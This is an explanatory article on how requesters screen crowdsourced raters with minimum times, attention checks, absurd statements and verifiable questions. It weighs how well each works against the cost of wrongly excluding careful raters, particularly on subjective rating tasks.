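# Screening crowdsourced raters: minimum times, attention checks and test questions, and what they cost when the task is a matter of opinion

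## Why some raters do not read, and how requesters try to find them

In crowdsourced rating, a person or organisation (the requester) pays people online (the raters) to judge items one at a time. Raters might judge whether a web page answers a search query, whether a post is hateful, or which of two summaries reads better. Researchers and companies use the ratings to survey opinion and to train and evaluate AI models. An answer is often a single click, which looks the same whether or not the rater read the item. Screening is the set of rules a requester uses to decide whose answers to keep.

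### From posting to payment

The process is best documented for Amazon Mechanical Turk, for two decades the standard marketplace for such work. According to its *FAQs*, a rater accepted a task, which started a timer, then followed the requester's instructions and submitted an answer, after which a similar task appeared. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject the work. Approval released the payment, and the requester could add a bonus. A requester could reject an answer they believed was wrong, and a rater who objected could write to them.

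A rater whose work was rejected lost the payment and could also lose access to later tasks, because requesters admitted raters by their past approval rate. In *How Crowdsourcable is Your Task?*, Eickhoff and de Vries used the default threshold of the time, 95%, for their 2010 experiments. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), an experiment in which online workers typed sentences for pay, treats fear of rejection as a reason for workers to meet a minimum standard even on a fixed wage.

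Paying per item rewards speed. If an item pays *p* dollars and takes *t* seconds, the rater earns 3,600*p*/*t* dollars an hour, so halving the time doubles the hourly wage. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, in *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels*, paid 25 cents for a task built around ten pages from digitised books. Their raters took 560 seconds on average, or about $1.60 an hour. Someone who clicked through in two minutes would have made $7.50 an hour. Average earnings as low as $1.60 were not unusual for the period. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 workers on 3.8 million tasks and found median earnings of about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time such as searching for tasks and doing work that requesters rejected.

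Fast raters are not necessarily careless. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* documents experienced raters who use keyboard shortcuts to finish sooner and so raise their hourly wage. Paying by the hour would remove the reason to rush but give raters a reason to take longer than they need, which is why flat rates remain dominant, according to Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*. The platform Prolific has requesters estimate the completion time and derives a minimum payment from it, as *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) explains. If the payment per submission is a flat sum, however, a rater who finishes early still earns more per hour.

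The share of raters who cheat seems to depend heavily on the task. Eickhoff and de Vries inspected submissions by hand and classed 38% of workers as malicious on a routine job, judging whether web pages matched search queries. They classed 2% as malicious on an unfamiliar job, judging whether pages suited children of different ages and filling in a short survey. Cheating was also more common when the work was repetitive. When raters judged one web page against ten queries in a row, 29% cheated, and the share was nearly a third lower when each judgement required opening a different page.

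Much of the evidence on screening comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which no longer exists. Its *Closure FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the date of permanent closure. Requesters now turn to platforms such as Prolific, or to firms that sell curated workforces and expert annotation. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the companies that recruit people to train models. Rates of careless work measured on Mechanical Turk may well not hold for a vetted workforce, though raters paid per item still earn more per hour by working faster.

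### Four raters behind one answer

Suppose a requester asks ten raters whether a post is hateful, and nine say yes. The one who clicked "no" could be any of at least four kinds of people.

- A careless rater was tired or distracted and did not take the post in.
- A scammer never meant to read it and wanted the payment.
- A willing rater read it but misunderstood the task, perhaps taking "hateful" to mean "threatening violence".
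- An attentive rater read it, understood the question and does not find the post hateful.

The term *low-effort rater* covers both careless raters and scammers, because a requester who sees only answers and timings can rarely tell them apart. Better instructions can help raters who misunderstood the task. Raters who read carefully but disagree with the others need no correction if the requester wanted opinions.

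Spammers can be hard to spot. Some tick every box or answer at random, and some now let an AI model answer for them. Eickhoff and de Vries describe a subtler strategy, the educated guess. When most pages are irrelevant to most queries, a rater who marks everything "irrelevant" will usually be right. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers, 19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other. Most of the spammers' answers had the same statistical profile as everybody else's. The few spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, rather than clicking at random as spammers are commonly thought to do.

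Kazai and colleagues tried to sort 155 raters into types by behaviour. They measured how often each rater gave a usable answer, how long each took, and how often each matched a set of reference judgements, which they called accuracy. They set the cut-offs at 60% for both usable answers and accuracy, and at the median of 468 seconds for time.

| Type | Usable answers | Time | Accuracy | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
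| Spammer | Low | any | any | 37 |
| Sloppy | High | Short | Low | 29 |
| Incompetent | High | Long | Low | 22 |
| Competent | High | Short | High | 25 |
| Diligent | High | Long | High | 42 |

The scheme has no separate category for attentive raters who disagree with the reference judges, so it labels someone who spends ten minutes on the pages but often reaches a different view "incompetent". That may be tolerable when raters are judging whether a book page is relevant to a topic, but it is much harder to defend when they are judging whether a joke is offensive. Kazai and colleagues treat the types as approximations and attach little importance to any individual's label.

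Dissent is also common enough to matter. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI replies. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one sentence follows from another, where disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

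### Four signals and two errors

A requester can use four main signals to tell these people apart. The simplest is *time*, since a response that arrives faster than anyone could read the item is suspect. An *attention check* is an item whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads it. Eickhoff and de Vries, for example, asked whether the web page was in a language other than English, and a wrong answer almost always came from a cheater. A *test question*, or gold question, looks like an ordinary item, but the requester has fixed its answer in advance. *Agreement* is how closely a rater's answers match those of other raters on the same items.

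Agreement needs some definitions. The usual way to turn several ratings into one is the majority vote, which takes the most common answer as the item's correct label. It gives the same result for a post that six of ten raters call hateful as for one that all ten do. The label distribution, 60% against 40% in the first case, keeps the difference. To measure how far raters agree over a whole dataset, Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, starts from percent agreement, the share of items on which every rater gave the same answer; other researchers average over pairs of raters. Either figure can flatter. Two raters who each pick "not hateful" 90% of the time without looking will agree on 82% of posts (0.9² + 0.1²). The kappa statistics correct for this:

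κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two blind raters get a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa works for any number.

A low kappa is hard to interpret on a subjective task, where attentive and competent raters can differ without any of them being wrong. Basile objects that it mixes the difficulty of the task with real differences of opinion. Crowdsourcing can also leave requesters with very little work by which to judge each rater. More than half of the raters in the study by Kazai and colleagues completed only one task.

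Any filter built on these signals can keep a low-effort rater or remove an attentive one, which is a false exclusion. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, found both errors in one survey of 1,000 workers. The survey contained two simple check questions, and 432 people failed at least one. Five experts then read the answers of the 665 people who had either failed a check or given less than perfect responses. Of the 233 in that group who had passed both checks, over 20%, or about 50 people, were deceivers who took care to satisfy the rules but wrote nonsense, such as "one, two, three" where the survey asked for keywords. Just over 6% of the 665, or about 40 people, had followed the instructions and given valid answers but failed a check. Gadiraju and colleagues attributed this to a lapse of attention, so the checks did detect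 real inattention, but removing these people would still have discarded usable work.

Combining checks can still miss most bogus respondents. In a study of online polls, Pew Research Center found that 76% of the respondents it had identified as bogus passed both an attention check and a speed check.

When most raters are attentive, a check can wrongly remove more people than it correctly removes. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 raters are low-effort, and a check catches 80% of them but also fails 10% of the attentive raters. It removes 80 people who did not read and 90 who did. A requester who looks only at the number of failures cannot tell that this has happened.

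### Collecting views or applying a rule

Whether the lone "no" on the hateful post is a mistake depends on what the requester asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In the descriptive paradigm, the requester collects raters' own views, as a sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech would. In the prescriptive paradigm, the requester asks raters to set their views aside and apply a rule the requester has written, as a social media company would if it needed its policy applied consistently to train a moderation model.

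Suppose a post says, "Landlords are leeches, every one of them." Under the descriptive prompt, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", yes and no are both good answers. Suppose instead that raters must apply a rule under which hate speech has to be abusive and target a protected group, and the rule's list of protected groups omits landlords. A rater who then answers yes has made an error. The same person could consistently answer yes to the descriptive prompt and no under the rule.

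Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement by having three groups of 20 Mechanical Turk raters label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for personal views reached 74% average agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, while the group given detailed written criteria reached 94% and 0.78. The third group was asked the same kind of question as the second but was given only a two-part definition of hate speech. Its agreement was about as low as the first group's, at 73% with a kappa of 0.15, so the short definition did not stop raters from using their own judgement. Earlier raters had split two to one on these posts, so ordinary material would probably produce less disagreement, but the comparison between groups still holds because all three saw the same posts.

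The purpose also determines what a requester can infer from disagreement. Under a detailed rule, a rater who disagrees with the others has probably misapplied the rule, or has found a gap in it, and the requester can retrain the rater or rewrite the guidelines. When the requester is collecting views, the same disagreement may be the information the task was meant to gather, and agreement no longer measures how well raters worked. Many requesters leave their purpose unclear. Röttger and colleagues reviewed eleven English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and found that five were strongly aligned with one purpose or the other, four leaned toward one, and two fitted neither. One of those two was the source of the 200 posts in the experiment.

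## Setting a minimum time

Most platforms record how long each rater spends on a page, so a minimum time is the easiest filter to set up. The requester picks a number of seconds and decides what happens to raters who finish faster. A minimum that does little harm if it triggers a warning can make good raters lose their work if it triggers removal.

### Removing, delaying and discarding

The strictest policy removes from the task any rater who works too fast. Appen, which runs a large crowdsourcing platform, lets requesters set a minimum time per page. Appen's *Guide To* quality control calls this a "speed trap" and gives a default of 10 seconds. The limit applies to the whole page, so the default would allow 2.5 seconds per item on the four-item page in the guide's example. The platform keeps the work a fast rater has already submitted, and a requester who distrusts it has to remove it separately.

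Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, set a much longer minimum time on CrowdFlower, a platform that later became part of Appen. Their raters saw pairs of rules that a computer had derived from data, such as ones for telling whether a mushroom is poisonous, and said which seemed more plausible. Anyone who finished a page in under 180 seconds lost access to the task.

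A gentler policy is to make raters wait before they can submit. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked Mechanical Turk raters to compare two AI-written answers to a question and blocked them from submitting a choice for the first 20 seconds. Each answer had about 50 or 100 words, so a pair took roughly 25 to 50 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The wait prevented instant clicks, but raters could still submit after reading less than half of a long pair.

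Other delays apply only to raters who rush. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes one used by the authors' company, Rapidata, which collects ratings through mobile apps. Raters compared AI-generated images, and anyone who answered faster than an expected minimum had to wait five seconds before continuing. A session of up to three comparisons took 12.5 seconds on average, so the wait probably cancelled most of the time a rater could save by rushing.

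Requesters can also let everyone finish and discard fast work afterwards. Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019) did this in *GoodNewsEveryone*, where raters labelled the emotions in news headlines. In one round, raters chose a headline's main emotion and said whether it would stir up an emotion in readers. This took 15 seconds on average, and the researchers excluded answers that took less than 10. A later round had nine questions per headline and a minimum of 70 seconds, but the average time was also 70 seconds (1.17 minutes). If that average covers all submissions, the rule probably excluded more than half of them, because a few very slow raters usually pull the average above the median. A minimum that close to the average removes many raters who are quick but not careless.

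Discarding fast pages lets the requester look at the times before choosing a limit, and raters cannot adjust to a limit they have never encountered. It also does less harm to careful raters who sometimes go under the limit. Suppose a careful rater has a 1% chance of doing so on any page, perhaps because some pages have short items. Discarding would lose about one in a hundred of the rater's pages, while removing raters after a single fast page would give this rater a 63% chance of losing the job within 100 pages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

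### Choosing the number of seconds

A requester with no data yet can start from reading speed. A common estimate for adults reading English non-fiction silently is 238 words a minute. Suppose raters have to read a 250-word reply from an AI model and then rate it on four scales, at about three seconds per scale:

reading time = 250 / 238 × 60 ≈ 63 seconds

total time = 63 + (4 × 3) = 75 seconds

threshold = 75 / 2 ≈ 37 seconds

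Halving the total leaves room for fast readers. A rater who finishes in 37 seconds and spends 12 of them on the scales would have to read 250 words in the other 25, or 600 words a minute. Hardly anyone can understand text at that speed, so nearly everyone below the threshold has skipped something. They may have had a good reason to, since the first line is enough to judge a reply in the wrong language.

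The argument for a stricter minimum is that half the total lets through a lot of partial reading. A rater who reads only the first 100 words also needs about 37 seconds. That would matter if, for instance, the requester wanted raters to notice mistakes near the end of a reply.

A much stricter limit appears in Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, who counted any answer faster than 350 milliseconds per word as too fast. They also cite a faster reading speed of 215 milliseconds per word for US college students. The 250-word reply gives very different limits depending on the rule:

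| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Half the estimated total time | 37 seconds |
| Reading alone, at the college students' speed | 54 seconds |
| Reading alone, at 238 words a minute | 63 seconds |
| Estimated total time | 75 seconds |
| 350 milliseconds per word | 88 seconds |

The 88-second limit would catch an average reader who rated the reply at a normal pace. Conrad and colleagues could accept this because the only consequence was a message on the screen. About 37 seconds is the highest limit the arithmetic justifies for removing raters.

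A single time limit also works poorly when texts differ in length. An average reader working normally would need only 25 seconds to read and rate a 50-word reply, and would fall below a 37-second limit. For a 400-word reply, the estimated total is 113 seconds, and half of that is 56. The best solution is a separate limit for each item, based on its word count. If the platform accepts only one limit for the whole task, the requester should base it on the shortest page.

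A requester can replace these assumptions with measurements by running a pilot, in which a few trusted people carefully rate a sample of items, and then setting the minimum somewhat below the fastest person's time. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2014) suggest how large the margin should be in *The Impact of Speeding on Data Quality*. If a survey usually takes 25 minutes, they reason, experienced respondents might finish in 15 to 20 minutes with no loss of quality, but a time of five or ten minutes would raise doubts about anyone. Raters also speed up with practice, so a minimum based on the first few items of a pilot will be too long for someone rating their two-hundredth.

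After collecting the real data, the requester can set the minimum at a fraction of the median time, which half of the raters beat. Greszki and colleagues tested three such cutoffs on each page of a German election survey of 1,153 people. On average, 22% of respondents were more than 30% faster than the median for a page, 15% were more than 40% faster, and 8% were more than 50% faster. They considered the 50% cutoff the safest. The other two also flagged young and highly educated people who seemed to be giving valid answers quickly.

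Even the 50% rule flagged 12% of respondents aged 18 to 29 but only 2% of those aged 60 or over. When Greszki and colleagues compared respondents with the median for their own age group, the gap shrank to 8.6% versus roughly 6%. This is a serious problem for requesters collecting opinions, because a filter that mostly removes young raters changes whose opinions the dataset contains.

Leiner (2019), in *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird*, turns the median into a speed index:

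speed on a page = median time for the page / respondent's time for the page

The index is the average of these speeds over all pages. Leiner caps each page at 3 so that someone who accidentally skips one page is not mistaken for a cheat. In Leiner's experiments, a cut-off of about 1.3 best separated careless from careful respondents. Leiner nevertheless recommends 2.0, or twice the speed of the typical respondent, on the grounds that people above it have probably not read the questions at all.

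The median time falls when many people rush. On a task that attracts as many cheats as the routine web-page judgements Eickhoff and de Vries studied, a minimum of half the median could be far too short to catch anyone. Comparing that minimum with an estimate from reading speed would reveal the problem.

### How much careless work speed reveals

The best evidence for timing comes from Leiner, who created careless respondents on purpose. In Leiner's fourth study, employees on a German volunteer panel filled in a questionnaire about communication with their managers. Leiner randomly assigned them either to take it as an ordinary survey or to imagine that they had no interest in the questions and only wanted to enter the prize draw. After Leiner dropped people who admitted to not following their instructions, 723 careful and 321 careless respondents remained.

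Leiner then set a cut-off for each possible warning sign so that it flagged as many people as there were careless respondents, and counted how many of the flags were right. The speed index found 86% of the careless group, which means it missed about 46 careless people and wrongly flagged about 46 careful ones, or 6% of the careful group. Checking for repeated identical answers found at most 57%, and checking for inconsistent answers did no better than chance. Only absurd statements planted in the questionnaire, such as "I have never ever used a computer", did better than speed, finding 92%, but Leiner tried them on only a third of the sample.

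These figures depend on the sample containing many careless people. In another of Leiner's studies, the careless group had 122 members and the ordinary group 10,580. Completion time was still the best sign of carelessness, but it correctly identified only 27% of the careless group, and about three of every four people it flagged came from the ordinary group. Some of those people may also have been careless, since nobody had asked the ordinary group how attentively they had answered.

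Leiner's careless respondents also had no reason to hide their speed. They were volunteers pretending to be careless, and they would not lose pay for answering too fast. When Leiner instead asked people to fake plausible answers, time was nearly useless for detecting them. It identified between 2% and 4% of the fakers in the large study. Leiner also warns against using time on questions of fact, because experts may answer quickly. Rating tasks can have the same problem if some raters know the subject well.

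Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* shows how much this limits a speed check in practice. The study covered 62,639 respondents in six samples: one from a crowdsourcing platform, three from panels that anyone could join, and two from panels recruited by postal address. Pew classed respondents as bogus if they said they lived outside the country, gave several answers that made no sense for the question, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything they were asked about. About 7% of the crowdsourced sample met this definition, against an average of 5% in the open panels and 1% in the address-based ones.

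Pew Research Center counted respondents as too fast if they took less than three minutes; the median was seven. This check missed 87% of the bogus respondents. An attention check that told people to choose "Silver" did little better, missing 84%. Together, the two checks removed only 7% of the bogus cases on the crowdsourcing platform, compared with an average of 29% in the other samples. The timer on the crowdsourcing platform also covered introductory screens, which made the speed check slightly harder to fail.

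The bogus respondents on the crowdsourcing platform were slower than everyone else, with a median time of 701 seconds compared with 489. Pew Research Center cites work by the research company TurkPrime that suggests why. Workers who hid their location behind rented servers took nearly twice as long as others, perhaps because they struggled with English or were doing several tasks at once.

Raising the limit from three minutes to four increased the share of bogus respondents caught from 13% to only 25%, while the share of all respondents flagged rose from 1.5% to 5.6%. If the six samples were of similar size, about 4% of all respondents were bogus, and roughly nine in ten of the additional people flagged were not bogus.

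These results are compatible with Leiner's. Pew Research Center's definition covers people who misrepresent themselves or answer without regard to the question, and many of them seem to have tried hard to look acceptable. Leiner's careless group just wanted to finish. A minimum time is a reasonable way to filter out people in a hurry, but it works poorly against scammers who have learned what requesters look for.

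Removing fast answers may not change the results much. In *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents*, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) removed them from nine online surveys. The distribution of answers stayed the same whichever rule they used to define speeding, and statistical models that explained one answer by others changed only slightly. They concluded that speeding mostly adds random noise, which can make real correlations look weaker. The research firm MeasuringU found a similar result in ten of its own datasets, mostly on how people use websites. People who took less than half the median time on a task did not give consistently higher or lower ratings. Those who took less than a quarter had lower success rates on 13 of the 14 tasks where success could be measured, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

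This is reassuring for a survey of a thousand people, where a few random answers hardly change a percentage. It is less reassuring for a rating task with three raters per item, where a single random click can decide the majority vote or make an otherwise unanimous item look contested.

Greszki and colleagues also found that the same respondent could rush through some pages and answer others at a normal pace. This is a reason to discard only a person's fast responses, unless nearly all of their responses are fast.

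### Warning people who rush

A rater who is warned by mistake loses nothing. Conrad and colleagues tested warnings in six experiments, each with between about 900 and 3,000 survey respondents. The seven key questions called for a number, such as how many overnight trips the respondent had taken in the past two years. Respondents in the warning groups who answered a question faster than 350 milliseconds per word saw a message saying they had been very quick, with a request to give the question enough thought and an offer to return to it.

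In the groups without warnings, between 37% and 85% of respondents sped at least once. Among people who sped, those who received warnings later sped on 10% to 24% fewer questions, though in one experiment the reduction could have been due to chance. One warning worked about as well as a warning each time someone sped, and very few people abandoned the survey.

Slowing down did not clearly make people more accurate. In one experiment the seven questions were simple arithmetic problems, so Conrad and colleagues could check the answers. At least six answers were right for 22.6% of respondents who got warnings and 22.0% of those who didn't. Among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, the share rose from 16.0% without warnings to 22.2% with them, while people with more or less education did not improve. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the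 more educated group and too hard for the less educated one. They may be right, but an effect in one group out of three is weak evidence that warnings improve accuracy.

Asking for a promise at the start may be at least as useful. In the same experiment, half of the respondents were asked to commit to reading each question carefully, and 99% of them agreed. The respondents who were asked sped on 2.0 of the seven questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, 38.8% got six or seven problems right with the promise and 26.8% without it. The promise and the warning reduced speeding independently of each other, so a requester can use both.

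There is less evidence for forced delays. Neither Wu and Aji nor Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen set out to compare their delay with a version of the task without one. Wu and Aji's results suggest that 20 seconds was not enough to secure careful reading. They used the raters' choices to calculate chess-style scores for each type of answer. Crowd raters scored long answers with several major factual errors above short correct ones, by 1025 to 970. A team of 20 experts, who spent about two minutes on each comparison, favored the short correct answers by 1029 to 892. The crowd's agreement with the experts was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08. It is hard to attribute that low agreement to careless raters, however, because the experts agreed hardly any better with the AI model GPT-4.

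### Waiting out the clock

Raters can meet a minimum time without spending it reading. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and kept 148 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Of these respondents, 41.5% said they spend the extra time on other things when a task has a minimum time. Huang and colleagues also quote a forum post by a worker whose survey threatened to reject people who went too fast. The worker completed the survey, made lunch, checked some messages and then submitted it.

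A low-effort rater who knows the minimum time can pass the filter by waiting, and can earn money elsewhere in the meantime. Waiting also makes the recorded times less informative, because a long time may mean either careful reading or a break. Even without a minimum, recorded times can be too long, since some raters keep several tasks open at once and every timer keeps running.

A minimum time reduces the income of honest raters who work fast. Someone who needs 45 seconds for an item but has to wait until 60 earns a quarter less per hour, unless they find something else to do while waiting. Rejection hurts them more, because they lose pay and their approval rate falls. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22.4% of workers said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. These are workers' own accounts, from the people who saw the task first, and some of the rejections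 may have been deserved, but the figure is still high enough to make automatic rejection hard to defend.

Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work because of the time it took, unless that time is humanly impossible. A requester can follow this advice and still protect the data by paying for fast work but leaving it out of the analysis. With a 37-second minimum for a 250-word reply, for example, the requester would pay for a faster rating, since the rater may simply read quickly, but would not use it. Rejection would make sense only for something like a four-second response.

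### Checking whether a rater slows down

Average speed is of little use for identifying raters who wait for the minimum time to pass and then click, but comparing their times across items might reveal them. With a 37-second minimum, such a rater will take about 40 seconds over both a 50-word reply and a 400-word one, whereas someone who reads them will usually take longer over the 400-word reply.

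Watanabe and Tajima (2021), in *Spammer Detection Based on Task Completion Time Variation in Crowdsourcing*, tried to build a filter on this idea. They wanted to avoid punishing people who work hard but are often wrong, which can happen when a requester judges raters by their answers. Their method correlates the time a rater spends on each item with the times other raters spend on the same items. A correlation near 1 means that the rater slows down where others do, and one near 0 means that the rater's pace is unrelated to the item. Because the method ignores the answers, it could in principle suit subjective tasks.

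The first results were weak. Watanabe and Tajima had 199 Mechanical Turk workers sort 70 photographs into seven kinds of dogs and wild relatives, such as huskies and coyotes. They used an established method to identify likely spammers from their answers, and found that those workers' times did not stand out. Within six of the seven categories, the average correlation between two workers' times was below 0.07, so even good workers did not slow down on the same pictures. The correlation was 0.18 for the dhole, a wild dog, because one photograph was a very large file that loaded slowly for everybody.

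Choosing items with more varied times helped a little. When Watanabe and Tajima left out the slow photograph and combined the five pictures whose times varied most with the five whose times varied least, the average correlation rose to 0.11, which is still far too low to judge an individual. Texts of very different lengths ought to produce a clearer pattern than photographs of dogs, because longer texts take longer to read, but the experiment did not include any. A requester could try the method on text by mixing short and long items in the pilot and checking whether trusted raters slow down on the long ones. If they do, it would be reasonable to review by hand the work of any rater who doesn't.

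## Writing and scoring attention checks and test questions that have a clear answer

Attention checks and test questions give more direct evidence of reading than the time a rater takes. They work even on a subjective task, as long as the question has a clear answer, because the requester can then tell whether the rater read the item without judging the rater's opinion of it.

The wording of a check strongly affects how many people fail it. Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* reports failure rates from under 1% to well over 50% for different checks in the same survey. Unless half of the respondents were careless, many of the people who failed the hardest check must have been reading.

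### Plain and hidden instructions

The simplest attention check is an instruction to give a particular answer, such as "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'" (Rettig and Blom, 2024). In a rating task, the requester can put the instruction in place of an item's text, for instance "This is an attention check. Please choose 'not hateful' for this post."

A harder version hides the instruction in a longer text. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) shows one that starts by asking people which activities they do most often, such as cooking or watching television. Several sentences later, it tells them to tick only the last option and to write in a box that they have read the instructions. Someone who reads only the opening and ticks "cooking" has answered the apparent question honestly but fails the check.

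Lundmark and colleagues tested whether people who fail such checks are really inattentive, using 66 online experiments with 194,433 respondents. Each experiment was designed to reproduce an effect already found in a laboratory, and each ended with a check. People who have not read the material in an experiment cannot react to it, so they should show no effect. 40% of respondents failed their check, and the average effect among them was 0.02, compared with 0.06 among those who passed. In 22 of the 66 experiments, the people who failed still showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, so many of them had evidently read at least part of the material.

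When the check's instruction was plain, the effect was 0.04 larger among people who passed than among people who failed. When the instruction was hidden in a long text, the effect did not differ between the two groups, so failing was no sign that a person had ignored the experiment. This is a good reason to avoid hidden instructions, although different experiments used different checks, so the contrast may have other causes. Asking people directly whether the researchers should use their data, with payment guaranteed either way, did not clearly separate the two groups either.

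### Absurd statements

A requester can also ask people whether they agree with a statement that cannot be true. Prolific's example is about swimming across the Atlantic Ocean to get to work every day. In a questionnaire, these statements blend in better than an instruction does. Leiner's planted statements identified careless respondents slightly better than speed did. Impossible statements fit less naturally among posts or AI-written replies, but a requester could include one in a short survey before or after the ratings.

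People can have good reasons for giving the "wrong" answer to an attention check. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through their answers to items such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Participants occasionally gave a valid justification for an answer that researchers would have counted as careless. This happened much more often with some items than with others, and items written specifically as checks tended to work better than improvised or borrowed ones.

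Someone who does everything on a phone might, after careful thought, agree with a statement like Leiner's "I have never ever used a computer". Researchers can also be wrong about how careful people will behave. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, included the gibberish statements "I am ffhjhl" and "I am sqnmmp", assuming that careful people's answers to the two would be unrelated. On the platform Connect, the answers correlated at 0.99. Kay concluded that this should have been obvious, since a person who has decided how to answer one meaningless statement will probably answer the next one the same way.

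Requesters who want absurd statements can draw on an open database of more than 660 items, described in Psychonomic Society's *Out-thinking sub-optimal survey responders*. Its scales cover both things that almost nobody does and things that almost everybody does, so a rater can't safely disagree with everything. It is still worth having a few trusted people answer the chosen items and explain any surprising answers.

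### Questions about the text

A comprehension question asks about something the rater has just read. In one of the experiments that Lundmark and colleagues used, people read about a referral bonus for an email service and then had to say whether they or a friend sent the invitations. Questions like this separated attentive from inattentive people better than any other kind of check in the 66 experiments, with an effect 0.08 larger among those who passed.

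*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* proposes putting a short passage with factual questions before the main experiment, so that everyone's attention is measured on the same text. In tests on national samples, these questions slightly outperformed other measures of attention, and people's scores were only weakly related to their politics or demographics. That weak relationship is especially useful to a requester collecting opinions, who does not want a filter to remove one group more than another.

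For a rating task, the equivalent might be "Is this post about housing, sport or music?" The question should be easy for someone who has read the post and hard to guess for someone who hasn't. It should also be unrelated to the judgement the requester is collecting. "Does this post insult landlords?" would be a poor check in a task about hatefulness, because raters can reasonably disagree about what counts as an insult.

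### Questions that require doing the task

A verifiable question goes further than a comprehension question by asking for work that nobody can do without examining the item. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, adopted this approach after their first attempt to collect opinions went badly. They paid raters 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article's quality on seven-point scales and suggest improvements. Almost half of the comments were useless. Some said only "None", and one rater pasted the same request for more pictures under every article. Eight people gave 73% of the suspicious ratings.

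In the second round, raters saw the same 14 articles, but before rating an article's quality they had to count its references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords that summarised it. The results were very different from those of the first round.

| | Without verifiable questions | With verifiable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 210 | 277 |
| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
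| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with experienced Wikipedia administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Kittur and colleagues suggest several reasons. Raters could see that someone might check their answers. Inventing plausible keywords for an unread article takes about as much effort as reading it, so cheating no longer saved time. And a rater who has counted an article's references and summarised its content knows enough to have an opinion on its quality.

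The fall in useless comments is too large to dismiss, even though Kittur and colleagues ran the two versions one after the other, without assigning raters at random. The other improvements are less certain, because some of the extra time must have gone into counting and, with only 14 articles, the rise in the correlation could easily be chance. The questions may also have influenced the ratings. Administrators look at references and structure when they judge an article, so making raters count references could bring their ratings closer to the administrators'. That would help a requester who wants a cheap substitute for experts, but one who wants to know what ordinary readers value would do better with a more neutral question, such as the one about keywords.

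Verifiable questions also make the task longer. At 5 cents per article, a rater working at the median pace would have earned about $2 an hour in the first round and 73 cents in the second. A requester who adds such questions should raise the payment to match.

### Which checks are fair

Prolific's rules are a good guide to what a requester can reasonably expect of raters, and requesters on that platform must follow them to refuse payment. An instructed check must explicitly state the required answer in an easily readable question, and it must not depend on memory or on instructions further up the page. The hidden instruction about favourite activities would be hard to defend under this rule, because it is meant to catch people who don't read the text above the list.

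For absurd statements, Prolific requires an agreement scale with no neutral option. Anyone who answers on the correct side of the scale passes, so either "disagree" or "strongly disagree" is acceptable for a statement about swimming across the Atlantic. Raters must not need any knowledge to spot the false statement, which rules out a claim that the 1980 Olympics took place in Berlin (they were in Moscow). A check is unsuitable if a person could justify the unexpected answer.

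Raters can lose their payment if they fail one check in a study shorter than five minutes, or at least two in a study of five minutes or more. Failing a plain instruction and failing an absurd statement can count towards the same total.

Prolific has separate rules for questions about the task's instructions, which it calls comprehension checks. Raters must be able to reread the instructions while answering, and they must get at least two attempts. The questions belong at the start, before raters have done much work. A requester can ask a rater who fails twice to withdraw. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* lists this as a reason for a return, which spares the rater the penalty of a rejection. This makes sense, because the rater may have failed because the requester's instructions were unclear.

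Prolific's *Who should I reject?* also says that scoring below an arbitrary accuracy threshold on test questions is not a valid reason for rejection. The requester can leave a low scorer's answers out of the analysis but still has to pay for them.

Prolific's *Failed attention checks* gives some reasons why honest people fail. If a check closely resembles the questions around it, people looking for shortcuts may skip text they have not needed so far, which does not mean that their other answers are bad. Someone who has read the same rating instructions above 50 consecutive posts can sensibly skip them above the 51st, but would then fail a check hidden there.

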